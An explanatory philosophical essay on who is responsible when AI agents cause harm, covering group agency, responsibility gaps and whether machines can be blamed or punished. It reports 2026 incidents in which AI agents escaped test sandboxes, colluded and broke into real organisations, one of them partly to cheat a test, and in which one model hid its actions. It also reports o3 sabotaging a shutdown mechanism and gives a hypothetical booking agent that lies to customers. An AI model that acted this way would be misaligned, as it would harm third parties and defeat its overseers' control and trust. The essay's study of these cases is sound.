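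This candidate does best on the first three questions. The false entry came from the model's disposition to write it, the same-day rule, and a tool that let the copy approving a payment also edit the record of checks. The firm can change each of these, run the same invoice again and see whether the false entry recurs. The main difficulty is deciding how much the system can change before it becomes a different system. If the firm replaces the model in March and rewrites the instructions in June, it could say that the system that cheated the bakery no longer exists. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank, and admit that continuity of beliefs and goals does not settle how much change an agent can survive.

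The other difficulty is identifying the agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) explains that a victim needs to link the action to an agent, and the agent to the person or company behind it. The first link is often missing because there is no sure way to tell one agent from thousands with the same structure, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. Engineers have proposed identifiers for individual agents and for separate conversations with one model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to know whether they will work at scale.

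A reliable identifier would help only if the agent could not easily get another. People find it hard to change their faces and relationships, an obstacle Leibo and colleagues call "identity friction", but a sanctioned AI agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) finds that the threat of a bad reputation may fail to restrain an agent that can easily start again under a new name. A business could also split itself into many small AI entities, so that each had little to lose. Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as a model, because a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. But a ship can't be copied quickly, so an AI agent would need something equally hard to replace, such as a deposit or a registration that it must have to trade.

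### The team

Arbel and colleagues use a story about identical twins to show why it matters whether several copies are one agent. Whenever Anna or Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter her, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But suppose each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Then Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will work. A Brazilian court did something similar in a paternity case. A DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

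If each of the firm's copies aims only to finish its own task, the third copy acted alone. If all five aim to get the bills paid, no matter which copy pays them, shutting one down is no penalty, because the others will carry on. There is a little evidence about what models treat as a loss. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their concern to their copies. But the warning also made the situation sound more dramatic, which could itself have increased resistance.

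A team might also have goals that none of its members has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the danger that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" of this kind. The firm could look for such an agent by blocking one copy's usual method and checking whether the others rearranged their work to reach the same result, which five copies that merely passed files along would not do.

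### How a company can hold a view that none of its members holds

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known theory of group agents, and part of it concerns voting. Suppose a company will sell a new child car seat only if the harness is strong enough, the frame is strong enough, and parents can fit the seat correctly. Its three directors vote on each condition separately, and the company follows the majority.

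| | Harness strong enough? | Frame strong enough? | Parents can fit it? | Sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Each director thinks the company should not sell the seat, but under its own rules the company concludes that it should. If the directors voted directly on the sale, they would reject it unanimously, but the company's views would then be inconsistent, because it would have accepted all three conditions and refused to act on them. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses formal results of this sort to argue that a group can be rational as a whole only if its view on an issue need not follow its members' views on that issue.

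If the seat fails and a child is hurt, each director can truthfully say they thought it unfit for sale. They may still be to blame for keeping a procedure that could overrule all of them. But according to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Braham and van Hees showed that a procedure like this can avoid both gaps in responsibility and what they call the "fragmentation" of responsibility only if one person dictates the outcome.

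Three copies of a model could take the place of the human directors in the table. They could check three conditions for a payment and together approve a payment that each copy would have refused on its own. This may happen less often with copies than with directors, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Companies contain people

Besides their use of voting, organizations and AI systems are alike in how we explain their behavior. List argues that we cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, whereas we can explain a crowd of pedestrians one person at a time. The same reasoning applies to sophisticated AI systems, and he suggests thinking of a company as an AI system whose hardware is social. *Can AI systems have free will?* likewise treats companies and AI systems as examples of a similar phenomenon.

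The most important difference between a company and an AI system is that people make up the company, while they only design the AI system and start it running. List thinks this makes the AI system's agency easier to separate from ours. The directors' votes and the company's rules together determine what the company believes, but no set of human beliefs determines what an AI system believes. He compares the system's designers to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

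Courtenage draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difference. He thinks founders shape a company much as engineers shape a machine, which would normally excuse both the company and the machine from responsibility. The company is still responsible because its members make free choices of their own, and a machine has no members. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its designers had determined very little about it.

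Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, adds that a company can understand moral matters because it consists of people who understand them. The directors of the car-seat company can see why a child's injury matters and change the voting rules because of it. So although the practice of blaming companies is good evidence that an agent need not be a human being, it is poor evidence that an agent can lack human understanding. A machine would need to understand moral matters itself, which Semler thinks is possible in principle.

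### People and machines as one agent

If a company gets its moral understanding from its people, it might keep that understanding after machines take over some of the jobs. The philosopher Christian Neuhäuser has argued that people and robots can form a hybrid agent that is morally responsible, and that the robots carry some of the responsibility for their part. Storrs-Fox thinks the mixed group can be culpable even though its AI members are not, but only for actions to which it could apply its moral understanding. This requires people to play an appropriate part in producing those actions. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that no such hybrid could be morally responsible.

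Storrs-Fox argues that we may not be able to leave the machines out and blame the human members as a group, because those people may not form a group agent by themselves. The left-handed employees of a company usually have no goals or decisions of their own as a group, and replacing all the right-handed employees with machines would not give the left-handed ones any.

Under his condition, the accounting firm and its copies may not be culpable for the false entry, since nobody on the staff took part in it. A rule that a manager must approve large payments might change that, but probably not if the manager approved 300 payments a day without reading them.

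Treating people and AI as a joint agent can also hide who made a decision. Leibo and colleagues warn that responsibility for a failure becomes diffuse when one company supplies the model, another the fine-tuning and a third the data. If the accounting firm tells the bakery that its "human-AI team" made an error, the bakery doesn't learn that a manager chose the same-day rule to earn discounts and let the copy approving payments edit the record of checks. A partial remedy, based on List's account, is to ask who knowingly operated the system, who authorised it and who designed it. In this case, nobody was operating the system that afternoon, the directors had authorised it, and the manager had designed the part that failed.

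Storrs-Fox does not want joint blame to replace individual blame. His main example is the British infected-blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients. Many people contributed, and he thinks each person's share of the blame may be so small that only the state as a whole is fully culpable. The bakery's loss is different because one manager's choices explain so much of it that little is left for a joint agent to answer for.

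## When a machine does harm and no person seems responsible

The bakery can blame the accounting firm's manager. But a machine could cause harm that neither its developer nor its user expected, even if the developer built it carefully and the user gave it a sensible task. This may leave a responsibility gap, in which no person is responsible for the harm.

### The argument for responsibility gaps

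Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this rule fails for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot predict what the machines will do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about autonomous weapons. Suppose a robotic aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have plainly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it up did not choose this target. Sparrow thought that only something we can punish can be responsible, and that we cannot punish an aircraft that cannot suffer.

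Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who build and use a learning machine sometimes lack this control and foresight.
3. The machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
4. There is nobody else who could be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

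Matthias thought that society could not realistically stop using learning machines and would have to face the responsibility gap. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

The second premise is ambiguous. "Control" could mean steering each thing the machine does, or only deciding whether and how it runs. "Foresight" could mean predicting a particular act, or only the kind of harm that might happen. Someone who parks a lorry on a steep hill with the handbrake off can't predict which car it will hit, but can foresee a crash. If that is enough foresight for responsibility, a machine's unpredictability may be a reason to blame the people who set it running, since they should have allowed for it.

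### The intrusions of 2026

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the break-ins happened while the companies were testing how good the models were at hacking, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

In July, OpenAI tested several models in an environment it meant to keep sealed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were mainly trying to cheat on the test. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents obtained a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. They also got into accounts on four other services. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI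 publicly identified the agent as its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI let outside researchers study over a thousand of the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

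Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

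In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. The model tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the set-up prevented it from doing so. It then broke into a third party's system and gained access to someone's personal information.

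Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed an error by Irregular, CTV News reported. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google says the model stopped each time it detected that a company was real (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026).

### Control and foresight in the tests

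OpenAI built the models and ran the July test. It could not steer each agent, but it could make an attack much more or less likely. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models over a hundred times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during this test. The monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI could also have stopped the test.

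OpenAI had some warning as well. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a similar test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Agents overloaded an internal service on 4 July, and OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling that outage did not understand why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI has since said that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

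Each of these people might have an excuse. The team in May had not seen an attack on another company, the staff on call were dealing with a single alarm, and the leaders didn't know what the first team had seen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that companies and bureaucracies produced gaps like this long before machines could learn. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. If a company can hold beliefs that none of its members holds, as List argues, then OpenAI may have known enough to be at fault even if no individual did.

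Matthias's argument fits the other companies' cases less well. The model's task in these tests is to break into a computer, so anyone who knew it was connected to the internet could have foreseen that it might break into the wrong one. Anthropic and Irregular did not know about the connection, but either could have found out by checking. Suppose a rifle club and the owner of its range each assume that the other has cleared the field, and somebody gets shot. Neither can reasonably use the unpredictable flight of bullets as an excuse.

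But the open connection doesn't explain everything. Anthropic wrote in July that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, pursuing their task even when this could do harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models, but its tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. Matthias's argument applies best to this part of the Anthropic case.

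The models differed in how well they met the two conditions. To find out what influenced each model, Anthropic restarted it from various points in its transcript with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped in the original test by chance.

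OpenAI's agents seem to have foreseen more than the people who ran the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they wanted to help the other agents. A few refused, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical". A person who knew this and could have refused would deserve blame for taking part. It is harder to say whether an agent that took part could have refused. Other agents running the same models did refuse, but the difference might be due to chance or to the messages each agent had read.

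The early version of Opus 4.6 had less control than the other models. It could presumably have done nothing until its session ended, but the setup gave it no proper way to refuse.

### How the first incident changes the next one

What people can foresee depends on what has already happened. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that proving someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Calo is talking about lawsuits, but the same is true of moral blame. If a careful company had run a sealed test in 2025 and its agents had escaped in a way that no expert thought possible, there might have been nobody to blame. If the company ran the same test with the same precautions in December 2026 and the agents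 escaped the same way, it would be to blame for ignoring a known danger.

An incident gives this kind of warning only to people who know about it. The table lists the date of each main event beside the date the developers found out about it.

| When it happened | What happened | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system | August |
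| April onwards | Three other Claude models break into three organisations | July |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies | End of July |
| Late May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission | Around the same time, but only one team |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 19–20 July |

Anthropic could have learned from the January incident before any of the others took place, but nobody there had noticed it. Ignorance is a poor excuse when finding out would have been easy, as it would be for a driver who never has his brakes checked. When Anthropic started looking on 23 July, it searched 141,006 test runs and identified three of the incidents by the next day, but missed the fourth. It is less clear that Anthropic should have thought to look in January, when no company had publicly reported an incident like this.

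Developers can now put rough numbers on the danger. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Suppose a tester made the original mistake again with one of the newer models, and that each run had the same 30% chance of going wrong regardless of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action in ten runs would be:

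1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Nobody could predict which run would go wrong, but the tester could be almost sure that one would. The real figure could be quite different, since models may not behave in a simulation as they do on the internet. Still, the tester would find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* quotes Jack Nelson, a security officer at the software company Ivanti, who compares the developers to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. The owner doesn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knows that it could. The comparison is fairer to developers in December than it would have been in January, when they had less reason to think their agents could do harm.

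### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "culpability gap" for cases where there is no one to blame. Their example is an avoidable automated-car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. They think such gaps give people less reason to take care, make victims less likely to be compensated, and may encourage the public to look for a scapegoat.

A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their actions to one another. For instance, a doctor who relies on an opaque AI system for a diagnosis might be unable to tell her patient the reasons for it. This kind of accountability is close to what Shoemaker calls answerability, and the doctor may lack it even if the diagnosis is right and she has done nothing blameworthy. Anthropic had a similar problem in July, when it explained the break-ins by what its models had written about their own beliefs.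 It later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

A public accountability gap arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, perhaps because they rely on AI systems from private companies that are hard to scrutinise. A company can also leave a government unable to explain an incident by reporting it late. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching health spending broke into an Australian government website. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that the government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it. Until OpenAI did so, no minister could have answered questions about the break-in.

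Finally, people may fail to see or act on their duty to prevent harm, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility. Their example is engineers or managers who look only at a system's technical benefits. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue may be another, if staff saw the agents' behaviour as a technical problem and did not think about who else it might harm.

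The investigations into the Hugging Face attack explained much of why the agents behaved as they did, but a good explanation may show that nobody was to blame. Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a single technical or legal fix will be enough. They recommend designing both the technology and the organisations around it for "meaningful human control", so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it.

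### Is there really a gap?

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim that people lack control. He argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Sebastian Köhler suggests looking at how people use agents as instruments. Even if an AI system is an agent of some sort, people who use it for their own purposes can be responsible for what it does. On either view, OpenAI could be responsible for the attack on Hugging Face because it chose to run the test.

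This works well when the decision to run the machine was a bad one. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he could have foreseen the danger before he started drinking. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July looks somewhat similar, since its agents had already got around its controls. But some decisions to take a risk are justified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the test where it tried to deceive a software maintainer. Since the institute knew about the connection, its only defence would be that the risk was worth taking. That would be harder to maintain now that agents have taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 of its runs.

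If a risk was worth taking and the tester took every reasonable precaution, it seems wrong to blame her for the harm that followed. Himmelreich could say that she still has to answer for it. But even then there may be a culpability gap, though nobody doubts that she was in charge.

Maximilian Kiener assumes that there are gaps in responsibility and asks whether people can close them by taking responsibility, much as a patient can permit an operation by consenting to it. He denies that a commander can make herself liable to blame and punishment for whatever her weapons do, but he thinks people can make themselves answerable for a machine's harm, even after it has happened. Anthropic did something like this in July, when it said that many factors had contributed but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This committed it to improving its tests, which is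 not quite the same as answering to the organisations it had harmed, although it did contact them. Kiener's approach could close the gap in moral accountability, but only if somebody volunteers, and volunteering doesn't make anyone deserve blame.

Daniel Tigard argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Much of what happened after July supports him, because it required no new concept of responsibility. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what had gone wrong and brought in outside investigators, and OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model that had trouble staying within the scope of its tasks.

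The practice worked less well when companies kept quiet. Google knew about its incidents by the end of July but thought they did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. It confirmed them only after a newspaper asked, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Tigard's argument also leaves open whether anyone deserves blame. People can demand explanations and improvements from a company even if nobody in it deserves blame, so such demands don't show that somebody does.

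Peter Königs asks why responsibility gaps would matter even if they existed, and argues that their consequences are less worrying than people think. Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of a problem, and OpenAI paused some of its training, although nobody had settled who was to blame. An insurer could also compensate a victim without blaming anyone. But Anthropic and OpenAI were under intense public scrutiny, so it is hard to know how careful they would have been if nobody had been looking for someone to hold responsible.

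Some victims may also want a person to resent or punish, and John Danaher calls the lack of a suitable target a "retribution gap". Hugging Face was a victim that did not want retribution. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and he decided not to sue for the time being. But he wanted some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to attacks.

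### Whether a partly responsible machine would close the gap

If a landslide had destroyed Hugging Face's servers, nobody would have spoken of a responsibility gap. The attack seems different because something chose a target and pursued it. Altehenger and Menges (2024) note in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that many writers on responsibility gaps already assume that AI systems are agents in a minimal sense, with something like beliefs and goals. A machine that was also partly a moral agent could make the gap smaller or larger, depending on which of the capacities for moral agency it had.

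The gap would be larger if the machine were only what Semler calls a deontic agent, which can do wrong without being responsible for it. If Mythos 5 is one, the security company whose systems it broke into has suffered a wrong, not just an accident. And if the people behind the test have good excuses, nobody is to blame for that wrong.

A machine might instead have a character in Shoemaker's sense but be unable to understand what its victims demand of it. If Mythos 5 is such a machine, we could fairly call it reckless, as Anthropic does, and perhaps think badly of it, but we could not fairly hold it to account.

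The machine could also be slightly blameworthy. When a six-year-old lets a neighbour's dog out and a car kills it, the child may deserve a mild telling-off. That is not enough blame for a dead dog, so people look to the parent who should have been watching. If the parent was reasonably careful, most of the responsibility gap remains. A slightly blameworthy model would likewise leave most of the gap after a serious break-in that its developer could not have foreseen.

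Blaming the machine would not automatically excuse the people involved, just as blaming one member of a five-person committee that opened an unsafe bridge doesn't excuse the other four. But another agent's choice sometimes does excuse people who contributed earlier. If a man borrows his neighbour's ladder and uses it to burgle a house, we don't usually blame the neighbour unless he had told her his plans. Similarly, a developer that has measured its model's recklessness can't use the model's choices as an excuse for failing to contain it. The excuse would be most plausible in a first incident, which is also when a gap in responsibility is most likely.

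Praising a model can also distract from people's responsibility. Google said that Gemini "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time. Stopping was better than carrying on, but the model had already broken into three companies, and its good behaviour afterwards doesn't change who should have checked the internet connection.

Models can do more to prevent harm than to take responsibility for it afterwards. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack and tried to stop the others from transferring private data. If more had done so, there might have been no harm. A model could close a culpability gap after the harm is done only if the model itself were blameworthy, to a degree that matched what it did. Opus 4.7's sensitivity to whether it had permission is some evidence of the capacities that blameworthiness requires. But in all four of its original runs, it recognised that it was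 attacking a real company and carried on without checking whether anyone had authorised the attack.

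## Whether blaming or punishing a machine makes sense

Whether a machine deserves blame is a separate question from whether blaming it would do any good. Altehenger and Menges leave the first question open and ask what blaming machines would achieve. Blaming people has several valuable functions, such as changing how they behave. If blaming machines would serve enough of these functions, Altehenger and Menges think we have some reason to do it, though other reasons might outweigh it. They use "blame" broadly, to cover open anger, unspoken resentment, and calm changes to a relationship, such as unfriending somebody online.

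Suppose a wedding venue uses an AI agent to manage its bookings and tells it to make as much money as it can from each date. A couple has booked a Saturday in June, and a richer customer wants the same date. The agent cancels the couple's booking. When they ask what happened, it says they cancelled it themselves. The couple could tell the agent off, the developer could retrain the model behind it, or the venue could stop using it.

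### What blame could achieve

One possible function of blame is retribution, or giving the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges reject it because they don't think it is good in itself for a guilty person to suffer, and they doubt that blame could harm a machine anyway. Most people dislike being told off, but current AI systems probably don't feel pain, and there is little reason to assume that criticism frustrates their desires. Retraining the model or withdrawing the agent might interfere with the agent's goals, but this would be retribution only if the agent deserved it.

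Blame can also change behaviour. Altehenger and Menges suggest that a human supervisor could review complaints and adjust a system's priorities, or that the system could learn from the complaints directly. They treated the second option as a future possibility, but developers now train models on people's judgments of their answers. Telling the agent off may get the couple an apology and their date back. However, this doesn't change the underlying model, so the agent could cancel another couple's wedding unless it keeps a record of the complaint. Retraining can have a lasting effect, but a model penalised whenever customers complain might learn to lie more convincingly. Withdrawing the agent protects the venue's customers without changing the model.

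Altehenger and Menges think machines might respond to blame better than people do, because a well-programmed machine wouldn't make excuses or blame someone else. However, Mythos 5 hid what it had done in the cyber-security test. Engineers could also learn as much from a neutral fault report as from an angry complaint, so this function gives people a reason to correct the agent, but not necessarily to blame it.

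Blaming a friend for a cruel joke starts a conversation in which the friend can explain herself, learn how the joke felt, and apologise. Altehenger and Menges doubted that anyone could have such a conversation with the language models of the time, which could not explain or justify their decisions. Today's models can discuss at length what they did, but the reasons they give may not be the real ones. So blaming a model can serve this purpose only partly, and only through conversation.

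People can also discuss a wrongdoer who cannot take part in the discussion. Altehenger and Menges point out that we still discuss what American slaveholders and German Nazis did, because this helps us understand what we should not do. Similarly, the venue's staff could discuss whether profit should ever count for more than a confirmed booking. They could have this discussion about any machine, even one they had already withdrawn.

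Blame is also a form of protest. Victims use it to say publicly that nobody should treat them this way, and they can protest against a dictator who will never hear about it. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes a quick journey over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians can protest against these priorities whether or not the car understands the protest. But they could also protest to the manufacturer, which can retrain the car or take it off the road. Blaming the car itself adds most when nobody chose its priorities.

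Someone who objects to a colleague's racist joke signals to the victim and everyone else in the room that she is on the victim's side. People often blame others automatically, so the signal is hard to fake and therefore fairly reliable. An employee who told the booking agent off in front of the couple would send a similar signal, even if the agent learned nothing. That signal might be weaker, though, because the employee would risk nothing by scolding software, whereas confronting a colleague can end a friendship.

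Finally, blame helps people manage their relationships. Altehenger and Menges take this idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and illustrate it with the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If he drew up careless staff plans, his employer could give the job to somebody else. A household could do the same with an AI system that neglected the staff plan to look for bargains online. People can clearly manage current agents this way. The venue, for example, can let its agent answer questions but not change bookings, or withdraw it altogether. However, people also stop using a lift that keeps breaking down, and nobody calls that blame. Altehenger and Menges would say that the agent is different because it makes decisions and can follow the standards of a relationship.

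### Blaming the innocent

Usefulness seems to be the wrong kind of reason for blame. Suppose money keeps disappearing from pupils' coats, and a teacher angrily blames a boy she knows to be innocent. The thefts stop, the class talks about why stealing is wrong, and the victims feel that the teacher is on their side. Her blame has served most of the functions on the list, even though the boy did nothing wrong. Tigard (2021) similarly acknowledges in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that theories based on consequences might not properly separate wrongdoers from other people.

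Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy. But they think a central moral objection to blaming the innocent is that it is unfair because it harms them. If blame cannot harm machines, this objection doesn't apply to them. Altehenger and Menges also think it may sometimes be permissible to blame children who aren't fully blameworthy, perhaps because it has good consequences.

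Altehenger and Menges address the worry that blaming the innocent is unfair, but not the worry that it is mistaken. Blaming someone usually involves judging that they did something wrong and are responsible for it. If the venue's owner had cancelled the booking himself, staff who blamed the agent would not hurt it, but they would be wrong about what happened. If the agent did cancel the booking but cannot be responsible for anything, resenting it is also a mistake, even if doing so is harmless and useful. So Altehenger and Menges show at most that it can be acceptable to treat a machine as if it were to blame. Their reply would also be weaker for a machine with feelings, because blame might hurt it.

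### Making responsibility easier to meet

If responsibility required less, some machines might deserve blame. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that the standard people apply to one another is quite low. For example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, so he keeps his next promise. The sting gives him a reason to keep promises in addition to the wrongness of breaking them, and nobody can see which reason he acts on.

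People rarely ask why someone did the right thing. Gogoshin concludes that our practices of praise and blame require sensitivity to approval and disapproval, but not to moral reasons. In people, this sensitivity helps produce the capacity to follow moral rules reliably, and Gogoshin thinks this capacity is enough for responsibility. A machine could have the capacity without this sensitivity, because its programming or training could make it follow the rules.

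This standard is much lower than Semler's, which requires moral understanding. Gogoshin accepts that acting for moral reasons is a higher achievement, but doubts that everyone we hold responsible manages it. A critic could answer that we do adjust our praise and blame when we discover someone's motives. If we learn that a man handed in a lost wallet only because he had noticed a camera, we take back some of our praise. Gogoshin agrees that people care about motives, but thinks we can't observe them well enough for praise and blame to depend on them.

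The standard would also excuse the machines that people most want to blame. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity to follow them, and so are not really responsible, although people treat them as if they were. By the same reasoning, an agent that lied to customers whenever it was profitable would not be responsible for its lies, while a normally honest agent that lied once might be.

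Gogoshin concedes that blaming a robot could create a "blame vacuum", because the robot cannot feel guilty and nobody can forgive it. Some people, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder, may also be unable to make amends, which leaves their victims with a similar problem. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would take responsibility on behalf of wrongdoers who can't and give their victims somewhere to turn. For the couple, this might mean a person who has to hear their complaint and find them another venue.

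Tigard applies Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to machines instead of looking for a single threshold. The booking agent might be answerable for its lie without being accountable, since it can apologise to the couple without having any regard for them. Tigard has suggested making machines more answerable by designing them to explain their actions to users.

He also thinks people could hold some machines responsible by using sanctions to improve their behaviour. He admits that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to people, and that sanctions are less likely to work on systems more intelligent than we are. His account leaves room for partial responsibility, whereas on Gogoshin's account a machine that follows the rules reliably enough is simply responsible. But an agent that changes after a sanction shows only that it can learn, which is not enough for any of Shoemaker's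 three kinds of responsibility.

### The wish for retribution

Many people want wrongdoers to suffer, not just to improve. In 2016, Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued that this wish will increasingly go unmet. His argument has four steps:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it.
2. Robots will cause more harm as people use them for more things.
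3. Robots lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and their makers often won't have intended the harm or been reckless about it.
4. So people will look for a deserving target and find none.

For the first step, Danaher cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off. In other studies, people who said they favoured deterrence still tended to base punishments on what the offender deserved. For the third step, Danaher thinks that when large teams build a robot, each member's share of the blame may be far too small to match the harm, though this does not excuse every maker.

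Insurance can ensure that victims are compensated, but it can't provide anyone who deserves to be punished. Danaher considers holding company bosses responsible for whatever their robots do, as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. He warns that this could punish people who don't deserve it. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for war crimes that his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them.

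Someone who believes in retribution could say that there is no retribution gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this but thinks an unmet wish to punish is itself dangerous, since people may pick scapegoats or lose trust in the courts. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) instead argues that we should not rely on the intuitions behind this wish. If that is right, it would be better to persuade people that nobody deserves to suffer than to find them a target for punishment.

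Punishing the machine might not satisfy people. In the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher thinks people who punished robots like this would be tricking themselves into believing they had found a deserving target. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's decision on whether to punish AI fails to meet the public's expectations. They call for research into what would satisfy victims.

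### What a criminal conviction would add

A court could already order the venue to compensate the couple without deciding whether the agent deserved anything. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) ask what criminally punishing the machine would add to civil remedies like this. One of their examples is Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases.

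The case for punishing a machine is strongest when no identifiable person is criminally to blame. Abbott and Sarch imagine a shopping program that was meant to buy things for college rooms but learned to buy drugs, in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. If strangers around the world had each written a small part of it, investigators might find that none of them made more than trivial mistakes.

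Abbott and Sarch think that convicting an AI program could deter crime, because developers, owners and users would be more careful if they could lose a valuable system. It wouldn't deter other programs, which don't respond to criminal law. They think a conviction would also officially condemn what happened, which might reassure victims that their rights matter. They don't think it would be unfair to the program, because the program has no feelings or well-being for a court to disregard.

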